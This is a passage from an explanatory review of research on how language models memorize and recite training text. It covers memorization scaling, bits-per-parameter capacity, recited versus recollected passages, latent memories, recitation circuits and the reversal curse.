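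p(k) R(τ(k)) = N

Three power laws go into the calculation:

- The frequency of a string is proportional to k^(−ρ), with ρ = 1 in this experiment.
- The number of presentations it needs is proportional to k^(−α), where α comes from the measurements.
- The rate r(t) is assumed to be proportional to t^β, and β is the unknown.

Dividing the presentations needed by the frequency gives the time of memorization, so τ(k) is proportional to k^(ρ−α). Summing the rate makes R(t) proportional to t^(β+1). The condition above then becomes

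k^(−ρ) · k^((ρ−α)(β+1)) = constant.

This can hold for every k only if the exponents cancel, which means that (ρ−α)(β+1) = ρ, and therefore

β = α / (ρ − α).

For the twelve-layer models α was about 0.7, which gives β = 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3. For the one-layer models it was about 0.85, which gives β = 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7. Doubling the training time would multiply the bits stored per presentation by about 5 in the twelve-layer models and about 50 in the one-layer models. The string of rank 1,000 comes up 1,000 times less often than the most common one, but with α = 0.7 it needs about 126 times fewer presentations, so the model memorizes it only about 8 times later.

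The estimate for the one-layer models is rough because the formula is very sensitive when α is near 1. An α of 0.8 would give β = 4, and 0.9 would give 9. The growth must also eventually stop, since a presentation can't store more than the whole string. Models of different sizes had nearly the same α, but the trend continued to higher ranks in the larger ones. On this account, larger models improve by following the same curve for longer.

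### A code from attention, content in the feed-forward layers

In the weight-swapping experiment, the hybrid still predicted the old strings better than chance, so its new attention weights must have supplied a cue that the old feed-forward weights could partly use. This gives a first idea of what carries over from one set of strings to the next. But the hybrid's recall was far from complete, so it clearly lost something along with the old attention weights.

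To find out what the cue contains, the team gave the one-layer models 1,000 strings they had never seen and trained linear classifiers to identify the string from the activations at one position. Classifiers using the attention layer's output were right more than 80% of the time early in training and kept improving, while those using the feed-forward block's output stayed well below 50% and got worse as training went on. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Since the strings were new, the attention layer must have learned to summarize any string in a way that distinguishes it from others, rather than to recognize particular strings. The feed-forward output probably distinguishes them less well because it has to indicate the next bit.

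Many attention heads always read from the same few positions in the string, whichever bit the model is about to predict. This suggests that the summary changes little from one bit to the next, so the feed-forward block can recognize the string in the same way throughout.

The team also copied a model every 50 steps, froze the copy's attention weights and trained only its feed-forward weights on unseen strings. The better the classifiers could tell strings apart at that stage, the more accurately the copy learned the new ones. Many things improve during training, so this correlation alone doesn't prove that the better code caused the better learning. But the feed-forward weights must have stored the new strings, since they were the only weights trained. Models with their attention weights set to zero learned almost nothing, but this result is less informative because their feed-forward blocks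 received only the current bit and its position.

### A memory that looks up whole strings

Nguyen and colleagues then built a simplified model to see whether these ingredients could produce meta-memorization. Its memory is a queue with room for M strings. Each string presented in training enters the queue whole, and once the queue is full, the oldest drops out. A learned matrix B turns each stored string into a key of H numbers, where H is the number of attention heads and is much smaller than the string's length.

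To predict the next bit, the model uses a second set of learned weights, A, to average the bits seen so far into a query, which also has H numbers. It then takes the dot product of the query with every key, and softmax turns the results into a weight for each stored string. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the total weight of the strings that have a 1 at that position. If three stored strings have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and their next bits are 1, 0 and 1, the probability of a 1 is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8.

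Training changes only A and B. When the team replaced all the strings, accuracy dropped and then recovered faster than it had first risen, as in the transformers. Recovery was steeper with more heads, because a longer key and query can distinguish more strings. In another version, the team trained A and B directly to retrieve the right string and froze them after replacing the strings. Accuracy on the new strings was about as high as it had been on the old ones, so the code worked for strings that A and B had never been trained on.

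A stored string in this model looks a lot like a chunk. It is a single record with its own key, and retrieving it with a partial cue supplies all of its later bits. However, Nguyen and colleagues built these records into the model, and the queue stores each string perfectly in one step. The simulation shows that a reusable code is enough to speed up learning, but not that a transformer's feed-forward weights contain records of whole strings. The classifiers don't show this either, since they tested strings the model had not stored. A sum of outer products that links the summary at each position separately to the next bit would fit the weight-swap and classifier results just as well.

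### How many bits a parameter can hold

Other estimates of capacity are higher. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. Because the facts were chosen at random, the number of bits to learn was known. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits, and a person's attributes came to 47.6 bits in total. Allen-Zhu and Li used the probabilities a model gave to the names and facts, but not to the filler words around them, to calculate how much of this information it had learned. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, using data with no general patterns to learn. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*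 (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

These studies measured different things. The 2-bit figure is for facts, not exact wording. Most of the biographies reworded the same facts repeatedly, and the models could answer questions about them afterwards. When Allen-Zhu and Li repeated one fixed biography per person, capacity was slightly lower, which they attribute to the model using some of its space to store the sentences themselves.

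That can't explain the gap between the 3.6 bits and the 0.5 to 1 bit of Nguyen and colleagues, since neither study's models had any language to store. One likely cause is the scoring. Under the 90% rule, a string at 85% is not counted, whereas the higher estimate measures how much information a model stores about each item, including partial knowledge. The number of presentations probably matters as well. A one-layer model with 10 million parameters would reach its limit at about rank 50,000, and a string of that rank appeared only about 34 times in training. Allen-Zhu and Li measured half the capacity when they cut exposures from 1,000 to 100, so 34 may be too few to fill a model. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their figures may depend on the threshold, string length, learning rate and architecture.

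Allen-Zhu and Li also tested models without feed-forward layers. These models still stored close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, though after 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention weights can therefore store facts too, given enough repetition. The division of work that Nguyen and colleagues found is what training tends to produce when a model has both attention and feed-forward layers, not a limit on what attention can store.

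All of these capacities are far smaller than the training data. A model with a billion parameters could store at most 3.6 billion bits. If each of Pythia's 300 billion training tokens carried 3 bits that the model could not have predicted from general knowledge of the language, the data would contain 900 billion such bits. The model could hold at most 0.4% of them, even if it stored nothing else.

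Because a model's capacity is limited, what it retains depends on what else is in its training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of useless text for every useful token, the model's capacity for facts that appeared 100 times in training fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special token to the start of each useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2. For facts that appeared 1,000 times, capacity fell by only a factor of 1.3, even without the special token.

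### Recited and recollected passages

Repetition also makes verbatim memorization more likely. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that the share of training text that can be extracted from a model rises with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, so each doubling adds roughly the same amount. It rises in the same way with model size and prompt length. Prashanth and colleagues call the memorization of a passage recitation if the passage occurs more than five times in the training data, and recollection if it occurs five times or fewer.

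Recollection is puzzling if every passage has to compete with billions of others. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues looked for an explanation in Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters (*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, 2026). For each model, they selected 32 recited and 32 recollected passages, all k-extractable with k = 32, and 64 passages that occurred with matching frequency but were not extractable.

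Each text z in a training step contributes one part of the change in the weights. Its effect on the loss of a passage x, which is high when the model gives the passage's tokens low probabilities, is

change in loss = −(sensitivity of x) × (size of z's update) × (alignment of the two).

The sensitivity is the length of the gradient of x's loss, which measures how steeply the loss changes as the weights move. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between z's update and the direction that would lower x's loss fastest. If it is positive, z makes x more likely, and if it is negative, z makes the model forget some of x. (With the gradient averaged over the whole step, the formula is exact.)

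The passages differed most in self-alignment, where z is another copy of x. In the 1-billion-parameter model, self-alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages through most of training, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the rest. So a repetition does more to teach the model a passage that it ends up memorizing than one that it doesn't. Self-alignment is below 1 because Pythia's optimizer rescales the change to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients, which turns the update away from the passage's own gradient.

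The rest of the training data affected the two kinds of memorized passage differently. Alignment with other texts turned negative for recited passages at about step 256 and kept falling until the end of training, but it stayed near zero for recollected ones. Weight decay, a routine shrinking of all weights, also eroded the recited passages more. If one repetition lowers a passage's loss by 0.1 and the other texts raise it by 0.001 at every step, the passage has to return every 100 steps to offset the increase. If the other texts have no effect on it, one effective exposure could be enough. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited passages need their many copies to repair this damage, while recollected ones lie in directions that other updates rarely affect.

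This can't be the whole explanation, because the passages that the model never memorized also had alignments near zero with the other data. Protection from overwriting can preserve a passage only after the model has learned it. The public versions of Pythia also lack the optimizer's internal state, so the team simulated one step at each saved version, with the passages added to the batch and momentum left out. Their figures therefore describe the effect a repetition would have had at that point rather than the effects of the actual repetitions.

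The loss on the recollected passages fell below the loss on the unmemorized ones by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. If a passage occurs at most five times, at random points, the chance that the model has trained on it by then is below 5%. The early difference must therefore come mostly from the text itself. These passages may be easier to predict, or they may resemble common texts without matching them exactly. By step 10,000, the 1-billion-parameter model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages, and it had only just reached its first plateau on a test of basic grammar. So memorization and grammar learning overlap, and some of what the final test counts as memory of a passage probably begins as ordinary prediction.

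Learning and forgetting were both strongest in the lower layers. Self-alignment and sensitivity peaked there, and other texts eroded the recited passages mainly in the lowest four layers. Self-alignment was greatest in the feed-forward layers, at about twice the level for unmemorized passages. This fits the division of work in the random-string models, but attention was also involved, since most of the weights whose deletion stopped the recitation were in attention layers.

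### Passages seen once

If training on other texts does not disturb some passages, a model should be able to retain one of them after seeing it once. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, using the 1-billion-parameter Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Amber. They kept only complex texts, which a standard compression program could not shrink below 80% of their length, and excluded any with a match of 30 or more tokens elsewhere in the data. They then gave the model a 32-token prompt and counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn its output into the true 64-token continuation.

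Most of these texts were never memorized. For the few that were, the number of edits rose and fell between saved versions but showed no overall trend. The model regained texts as often as it lost them, although it never trained on them again. The random-string models, by contrast, forgot their first set of strings once the second replaced it. In those models the new strings competed with the old ones for the same small capacity, whereas most updates in ordinary training seem to have little effect on a rare passage.

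Duan and colleagues suspected that the texts which came back had been in the weights all along. They took texts that needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the following 10,000 steps. They then made 200 copies of the model from step 10,000, added a little random noise to every weight, and kept the best output for each text. Many of the texts reappeared. The same procedure didn't recover texts that the model had not yet read or had read but not memorized. Sampling 200 outputs from the unaltered model didn't recover the lost texts either, though that model gave them clearly higher probabilities than unmemorized texts. A model can thus still store a text that is missing from its greedy output, and a small change in the weights can make the text reappear. Duan and colleagues argue that further training acts on these texts much like random noise.

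It is less certain that the model had been trained on them only once. One example is a blog disclaimer saying that readers should verify product claims with the manufacturer, and another is a chat-room bot's stock reply in Spanish directing a user to a different channel. Texts like these circulate in many versions, and a version with a small change every 20 tokens would pass the 30-token filter. The later Pythia versions add an instruction for joining the channel that the original passage does not contain, as if they were mixing several variants of the message. The noise experiment still shows that the information was in the weights at step 10,000, but it may have come from several similar texts.

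### Whether larger models memorize faster

The patterns that texts share may also determine when a model memorizes those texts. In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on mixtures of datasets. The models memorized each dataset in a burst rather than at a steady rate, and the bursts came in a consistent order, as though each depended on finding the pattern behind that dataset. Recent exposure did not determine which sequences the models retained. Patterns that were easy to learn also helped on unseen data, but more complex ones did not.

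In data with weak patterns or none, larger models sometimes memorized later than smaller ones, which Panwar and colleagues call overthinking. This conflicts with *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022), which found that larger models memorize training data faster in every setting tested and tend to forget less. Nguyen and colleagues also found that larger models memorize faster on random strings, which have no patterns. Eichin and colleagues report that results from the Pythia models contradict the finding about speed but support the one about forgetting, since other texts and weight decay eroded recited passages less in the larger models.

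The evidence from Pythia is weaker on memorization speed than on forgetting. For each model size, the team sampled passages that that model had memorized by the end of training. A large model's sample can therefore include difficult passages that a small model never learns, which would make the large model look slow. A fair comparison would track the same passages across all model sizes.

The conflict between the random strings and overthinking is harder to resolve. In the random-string experiments, the advantage of larger models depended on the code that attention learns, and the models could learn it from some very common strings. A dataset in which every sequence appears equally often has no such strings, so a large model might take longer to learn a useful code. Learning rates could matter too, since Nguyen and colleagues used one fixed rate for all sizes and their largest models failed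 to converge. Training the same models on both kinds of data, with the learning rate tuned for each size, would show whether either explanation is right.

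## How a memorized passage is recited

After training has stored a passage in the weights, the model still has to produce it one token at a time. According to Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*, most models with about 7 billion parameters can recite the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, which ends with "perfectly normal, thank you very much". Given the sentence up to "normal,", a model has to recognize it and make "thank" the most likely next token. The model then runs again with "thank" added to the text, and repeats this process until the sentence is complete.

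### Recognizing the prompt

A model can often recite a memorized passage from fewer than the 32 prompt tokens used in the standard test. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared 20 models from six families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters, and shortened the prompts for memorized passages. In the Pythia models and in StarCoder, a family of code models, half the prompt or less was often enough to produce the same 32-token continuation.

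In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) tested which tokens GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model from 2021, relies on when it recites a memorized passage. They collected 442 paragraphs of 100 tokens whose second half the model reproduced exactly from the first. Then they replaced the tokens of the first half one at a time with random ones, and counted how many tokens the model still got right before its first mistake. On average, tokens close to the end of the prompt had the largest effect. But in one paragraph, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the end, lowered the count from 50 to 5. When a replacement caused a mistake, the model usually continued with fluent text that could pass for a paraphrase of the original.

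The team also measured how strongly each weight affects the model's loss on these paragraphs, while holding its output on other text steady. One attention head in the second layer stood out. It attends mainly to rare tokens, such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", and these were often the tokens whose replacement disrupted the recitation most. Attending to rare tokens would be a sensible way to recognize a passage, since a few unusual words usually identify a text better than many common ones. But the measurement shows only that small changes to the head's weights would disturb the recitation. It doesn't show that recognition happens there, and the team's patching experiments pointed to other components.

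A model can also recite a passage when a rare token is missing from the prompt. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) gave Pythia 6.9B altered versions of the Harry Potter sentence. The model still produced the original ending when the Dursleys lived in Oak Street, and when the couple were "Mr and Mrs Slytherin" of number twenty-one. It failed when the couple were named Kingsley, and when the name and address were right but "proud to say" became "glad to say". It succeeded on one version about the Weasleys (like Slytherin, a name from the books) but failed on another that was closer to the original wording.

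Replacing a word with a related one was generally more likely to preserve the recital than replacing it with a random one. So the cue is a pattern in the hidden states that several wordings can produce, much as an associative memory can return the right output for a slightly wrong key. However, the Harry Potter sentence is very widely quoted, and a passage with fewer copies in the training data may need a more exact cue.

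### Choosing the next token

Once the model has recognized the prompt, it has to produce the next token. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) traced this process layer by layer, using idioms such as "play it by ear", whose last word is hard to guess without knowing the phrase. They drew idioms from several existing collections and removed those with fewer than four words, those whose last word resembles an earlier one in meaning, and those that models could complete from only part of the phrase. The medium-sized GPT-2 correctly completed 364 of the remaining 814, and the team counted these as memorized.

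Haviv and colleagues used the logit lens to read off the rank and probability of the model's eventual answer at every layer. In the medium GPT-2, the last word of a memorized idiom started at about rank 6,000 on average, compared with about 3,000 for predictions that did not come from memory. In the lower layers, the word climbed almost to the top rank while its probability stayed close to zero. This is possible because the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a token can rank first with a probability of only a few per cent. In the upper layers, the probability rose steeply to more than 0.6. They call the two phases candidate promotion and confidence boosting. For short passages from Wikipedia and for idioms that the model didn't know, the phases were less distinct and the final probability was only about 0.2. The large GPT-2 and two sizes of BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, gave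 similar results.

To test whether the early layers choose the word, the team silenced all but the ten most contributing feed-forward neurons in each layer, in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the first layer changed the answer for all 100 idioms tested. The effect fell steeply over the first ten layers, and in the upper layers silencing neurons rarely changed the answer, though it lowered the model's confidence. This supports the view that the model selects the word early. It is weaker evidence that the early layers retrieve the idiom from memory, because they also join tokens into words, and a model that can't read the prompt will fail at any task. The team silenced neurons only for memorized idioms, so the experiment can't show whether this disrupted retrieving the idiom or reading the prompt.

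Chen and colleagues applied the logit lens to their 20 models and found that the second phase, a jump in probability in the late layers, also occurs for unmemorized text. Memorized tokens differed mainly in reaching higher probabilities, often above 0.5, well before the last layer. This suggests that the contrast in the GPT-2 experiments came partly from the choice of texts. A sentence from Wikipedia can usually continue in many ways, so even a perfect model would assign a lower probability to its next word than to the last word of an idiom, which has only one correct ending.

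Haviv and colleagues saw the effect of such alternatives when they tested factual statements, such as those about a person's native language. For the 786 statements that the medium GPT-2 completed correctly, the answer went through the same two phases, but its probability then dropped from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers. The team checked 100 of the prompts and found that 82 had more than one correct continuation among the model's top five tokens.

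### Noise and missing heads

Chen and co-workers still think that the early layers play a special role in reciting memorized text. They added random noise to the first layer's output and compared the activity in later layers with that of an undisturbed run. The two runs differed most in the early layers and became more alike in later ones, as though the network were removing some of the noise. They converged less when the text was memorized. The team concludes that recitation depends on more easily disrupted pathways, and hypothesizes that early layers assemble the information that late layers turn into output.

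Stoehr and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since replacing a prompt token disrupted memorized continuations less than other text. However, they compared only the model's outputs, while the noise experiment also compared its internal activity. A token with a probability of 0.9 can lose much of its lead and still be the most likely, so the model may still recite a passage even when its internal activity has clearly changed. The noise also affected every position, whereas replacing one token leaves the rest of the prompt intact.

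Chen and colleagues also ablated attention heads one at a time, replacing each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer, and ranked the heads by how much the recital changed. (The paper's formula counts the tokens that stay the same, which would reverse the ranking, but this is presumably a mistake.) They then compared lists of the top 20% of heads, measuring overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists would have an overlap of 11%, since 4% of all heads would be on both lists and 36% would be on at least one.

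| Model | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Heads on the list for every domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 68% | 15% | 0% |
| StarCoder 7B | 97% | 14% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 91% | 21% | 3.1% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 97% | 22% | 1.4% |

In these models, memorized passages of the same type of text depend on largely the same heads, while the sets of heads for different types overlap only somewhat more than chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the few heads common to all types serve memorization itself. But they tested the effect of ablating heads only on memorized passages, so the model may need these common heads for any text, and it may use the same heads to recite code as to write new code. Testing unmemorized passages of the same types would help settle this.

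The distribution of important heads over the layers also differed between model families. It was very similar among Pythia models of all sizes, and there were similarities across the three generations of OLMo, but unrelated families had less in common. So a head that matters in the second layer of GPT-Neo 125M may not have a counterpart at the same depth in other models.

### A copy that never saw the passage

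A recited passage can contain many tokens that the model would have predicted without having seen the passage. To separate these from memorized tokens, Huang and colleagues compared models that had and had not seen the same passages. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model, one on the original training data and the other on the same data with new sequences inserted at regular intervals. The sequences were 256 tokens long and came from texts more recent than Pythia's training data, such as news reports, scientific papers and code in new programming languages. The team also made a version of each sequence with its tokens in random order.

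Models that had trained for longer beforehand memorized longer stretches from the same number of presentations. The shuffled versions were generally harder to memorize than the originals, even though their unusual combinations would make them easy to identify. This limits how much of memorization rare tokens can explain. The models seem to need ordinary knowledge of language as well.

Showing the model a text once had little effect. With 128 texts in each training step, Pythia 6.9B could then reproduce at best about 12 tokens of an original sequence and about 5 of a shuffled one. It reproduced fewer tokens of the originals as the number of texts per step grew, and Pythia's real training used 1,024. Huang and colleagues therefore doubt that models of this size can memorize an arbitrary passage they have seen only once. When they examined rare sequences that the model could recite, 54% were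 templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and 21% were variants of other texts. The rest followed a repeating pattern or combined common phrases. One was a list of medical abbreviations with their meanings, which an earlier version of the model could produce before training reached that text.

### What each token depends on

The next experiment helps test whether the prompt produces a single code for the whole passage. If it does, and the model reads each token from that code, damaging the code should disrupt every token of the recitation.

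Huang and colleagues let a model with 160 million parameters continue 50 of the inserted sequences. For each memorized token, they replaced the hidden state at one prompt position in one layer with a state from random text, and recorded how often the model still produced the right token. They repeated this for every prompt position and layer. A token's dependence on the prompt is

1 − (the lowest share of correct predictions after any single replacement).

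The score is 0.8 if the most damaging replacement leaves the token correct in 20% of cases, and 0 if no replacement has any effect. The printed formula uses the highest share of correct cases, but the explanation after it only makes sense with the lowest. The first token always scores 1, because replacing the last layer's state at the end of the prompt replaces the prediction itself.

Tokens depended less on the prompt as the recital went on. In the Harry Potter sentence, "thank" depends on the hidden state at "Dursley" in layer 9, which probably reflects the name's connection with the books. The later token "much" depends only on "thank" and "very", which the model has just produced. Other tokens followed grammatical links. For example, an object depended on its verb, and a closing bracket depended on the opening one. Where the text had no clear structure, tokens depended on more of the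 prompt, especially its rarer tokens. The team found the same pattern in Pythia 6.9B with 50 passages that the model had memorized during its original training.

No single state in the prompt contained the whole passage. The model appears to store information about only some of the tokens and predict the rest from its general knowledge of language. In support of this, a copy of the model that had never seen the sequences also predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens correctly.

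A second experiment left out these easily predicted tokens. The team copied hidden states from the model that had memorized a passage into one that had not, while both processed the same prompt. With states from the last layer, the receiving model produced the right next token in 85% of cases. Some copied states also let it produce the second token, but almost none let it produce the first four. The states computed from the prompt therefore do not contain the passage in a form that another model can read out. The model that memorized the passage has to draw on its own weights again at each step to continue it.

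This counts against only the simplest kind of code. Memory researchers describe short-term memory as able to hold a pointer to a chunk in long-term memory. If the prompt produced such a pointer, copying it into a model without the chunk would be useless, so the second experiment would give the same result. The first experiment is harder to reconcile with a pointer, but it replaced only one state at a time. If two positions held copies of the pointer, damaging either one alone would have no effect. The model could also form a new copy at each token it produces. "Much" is so predictable after "thank you very" that its independence from the prompt shows only that the model didn't need a code there. A stricter test would replace several states at once and score only the tokens that the other copy of the model gets wrong.

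### Memory in the ordinary machinery

The two copies also made it possible to measure how much of the computation in a recital is the same as in ordinary text prediction. For a given feed-forward layer, Huang and colleagues tested the model that had not seen the passage in three situations. In each, it received the other model's hidden state from just before that layer, but the layer's own contribution varied:

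- p(none): its own layer, working from its own input.
- p(in): its own layer, working from the other model's input.
- p(out): the other model's output for that layer.

Here p is how often the model produced the right next token. The share of the layer's contribution that did not require new weights is

[ p(in) − p(none) ] / [ p(out) − p(none) ].

If the three figures were 10%, 40% and 60%, the share would be 30/50, or 0.6. The actual share was above 0.5 for most feed-forward layers, and an equivalent measure gave similar results for attention. The share fell to about 0.3 in a few lower layers, whose weights probably hold more of what the model learned about the passages. Even in those layers, weights that had not been trained on the passages could partly support reciting them.

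In another test, the team froze all the attention weights during the extra training. The model still memorized sequences that appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, but not those that appeared once in every 50,000. This agrees with the experiments on random strings, in which attention supplied a reusable cue and the feed-forward layers stored the content. The layer-by-layer comparison used only the 160-million-parameter model, so its results may differ in larger models.

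### Starting and continuing

If later tokens depend mostly on the text just produced, continuing to recite a passage may require less of the network than starting to recite it. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, 2025) looked for the connections in GPT-Neo 125M responsible for starting and for continuing. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model had memorized and shortened each prompt until the model no longer recited the passage.

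To study how a recitation starts, the researchers paired each shortened prompt with a similar one that the model had not memorized. One pair used articles about a South Korean fencer and a South Korean sprinter. The memorized text has a full stop after "fencer", but with the shortened prompt the model gave "who" a higher probability. After "sprinter", it predicted a full stop. The researchers then copied activations from the sprinter run into the fencer run along selected connections between components, looking for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that would shift the model towards the full stop. A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, produced 95% of the shift that copying everything would have produced.

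The continuation test added one more token to the shortened prompt, either the memorized one ("field") or the model's own choice ("politician"). After "is a Pakistani field", the model continued with "hockey", as in the original. After "is a Pakistani politician", it continued with "who". Here 14 connections were enough to explain 98% of the difference.

The starting circuit also worked on the continuation task. Copying activations from the wrong branch through its 141 connections cut the model's accuracy on the memorized token from 97% to about 12%, the same drop as copying all activations. The 14-connection continuation circuit, however, produced only 41% of the full effect on the starting task. Lasy and colleagues conclude that circuits that can start a recitation can also maintain it, but circuits that only maintain a recitation cannot start one.

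The design of the comparisons makes this less certain. In the continuation task, the two prompts differ only in their last token, so the small circuit may be what the model uses to get from "field" to "hockey" whether or not it has memorized the article. That would fit the finding that many later tokens depend only on the words just before them. In the starting task, the activations that produce the full stop come from an article the model had not memorized, so they may also carry only a general tendency to produce a full stop and nothing about the fencer.

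Further tests add to the doubt. Both circuits could stop recitation in other kinds of text but were much worse at causing it. On general web pages, the 14-connection circuit lowered accuracy on the memorized token from 90.5% to 4.5%, but in the reverse experiment raised it only from 5.2% to 23.8%. The circuits also performed poorly when the team replaced activations with zeros or averages rather than with those from the matching prompt. These results all come from one small model, the same one in which Stoehr and colleagues found the head that attends to rare tokens.

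### Recalled and guessed passages

Some passages that pass the test for memorization hardly need to be memorized, because most of the continuation is already in the prompt. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, AAAI 2026) proposes separating these from passages that a model recalls. It counts a passage as guessed if it follows a repeating or counting template, or if at least about half of the continuation overlaps with the prompt. One example is a drawing program in which every line repeats the one before with the numbers raised by one. All other k-extractable passages count as recalled.

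To test whether this division reflects a difference inside the model, they used the attention weights of three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. For a sample of 64 tokens, the weights in each layer form a 64 × 64 grid that shows how strongly each token attends to each earlier one. They trained small image-recognition networks to sort these grids into guessed, recalled and unmemorized passages, and trained others to sort them by the older division into recitation, reconstruction and recollection. They scored each scheme by the category its networks recognized least well, with 100% meaning no errors. The new scheme scored 89.0% and the old one 64.7%. The old scheme has four categories instead of three, which makes the task harder, but when the scores are rescaled so that random guessing gets zero, the new scheme still leads by about 84% to 53%.

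Most of the improvement came from ignoring the number of copies in the training data. A three-category scheme that kept the old, narrower definition of reconstruction scored 87.7%. Passages with few copies therefore seem to involve the same attention patterns as either passages with many copies or guessed passages. This supports Huang and colleagues' view that memory for passages seen once or twice is often an illusion. It does not show that guessing is a separate kind of memory, because a text that repeats itself leaves traces of induction in the attention weights even if the model has never seen it.

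The image-recognition networks relied on different layers for each category. In Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, guessed passages stood out most in layer 6, where tokens in the continuation attend to matching tokens in the prompt. Recalled passages stood out in layers 31 to 36, where tokens attend mainly to the few tokens just before them. Dentan and colleagues think the model uses this short-range attention to fill the gaps between memorized tokens. They also found that 54% of the passages in Stoehr and colleagues' study were code, and suggest that the head in the second layer is mainly used for guessing. But that head attends to rare tokens, and it isn't obvious why guessing the next line of a regular program would require them.

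The attention differences in late layers are hard to reconcile with the idiom experiments, in which silencing late feed-forward neurons rarely changed the answer. But the two studies looked at different components, and the attention grids show only where the categories differ, not which layers recitation depends on. Dentan and colleagues ran no ablations and tested only Pythia.

How a passage is recited may depend as much on the kind of text as on the model. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, highly structured text such as code made up 74% of what Pythia 12B had memorized, and free prose only 9%. For OLMo 2 32B, structured text made up 40% and prose 48%, although the prose figure includes some mixed text. Most of the detailed experiments on recitation used Pythia or GPT-Neo, which were trained on the same collection of text, so their findings may apply better to code and boilerplate than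 to novels.

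## Whether a memorized passage is a separate item in the model

Although a model recites a passage one token at a time, it might store the passage as a separate item. In that case, the title might let the model retrieve any sentence in the passage, and an edit to the weights might delete the passage without damaging the model's memory of others. Researchers have tested both possibilities, often with text they taught the model themselves.

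### Starting in the middle

Computer scientists distinguish sequential access to a memory, which starts at the beginning and reads on, from random access, which can start anywhere. To find out which of these a language model has, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, trained the large GPT-2 further on 440 Wikipedia paragraphs, each with a label, such as its article's title or a number. For 400 of the paragraphs, the training also included requests to recite the paragraph from its label, and the other 40 were used for testing.

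The model recited 95% of the test paragraphs exactly when the labels were numbers and 85% when they were titles. It also recited 95% exactly when the team replaced the paragraphs with random characters.

The team then put numbered markers around each sentence and asked for one sentence at a time. The model got 34.5% of the sentences exactly right, compared with 97% when the prompt contained the paragraph. Most of the correct answers were first sentences, and accuracy fell sharply for later ones. The 40 test paragraphs had 200 sentences, so a model that could reproduce only the first sentence of each paragraph would have scored 20%.

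The model had nevertheless stored the later sentences. When it recited the whole paragraph before giving the requested sentence, its score rose to 98.5%. Once the recited text is in the prompt, the model can attend to any position in it and only has to copy the requested sentence.

The team also solved the problem by training the model on several versions of each paragraph, each with a different sentence moved to the front. The model then got every requested sentence right. Repeating the original paragraph the same number of times instead lowered the score to 23.5%, so the extra training doesn't explain the improvement. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the model still reads its memory from the start, but every sentence is now at the start of some version.

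Questions about the content of a paragraph gave a similar result:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training on the paragraphs | 9.0% |
| Trained on them, no title in the question | 22.0% |
| Trained on them, title in the question | 26.7% |
| The same, reciting the paragraph first | 59.7% |
| Paragraph in the prompt | 73.7% |

An associative memory that links each stretch of text to the next token would behave this way. The cue for the third sentence is the text before it, and a request for "sentence 3" of a numbered document doesn't resemble that cue. But the model may instead have memorized the answers to the practice requests without learning how to find a sentence in any paragraph. The team found the same difficulty in Llama 2 7B, the largest model it tested.

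Similarly, a person who knows a poem by heart may have to run through the opening lines to find the fifth. The results are therefore evidence against the model storing a passage as a record it can read from any point, but they are compatible with it storing the passage as a chunk that it recalls from the beginning.

### From A to B but not back

A model may also recall a stored fact in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 models on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Thirty of the facts put the description before the name, and each appeared in 30 wordings. The largest model produced the right name from a description 96.7% of the time and the right description from a name 0.1% of the time. On 30 other facts, which put the name first in training, it scored 50% in the trained direction and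 0% in reverse.

For the facts with the name first, Berglund and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct name after the description. It was no higher than that of a random name from the same set, so the exact-match score does not miss partial knowledge. Larger models did no better, and including other facts in both orders did not help. Models can easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so the failure is not one of logic.

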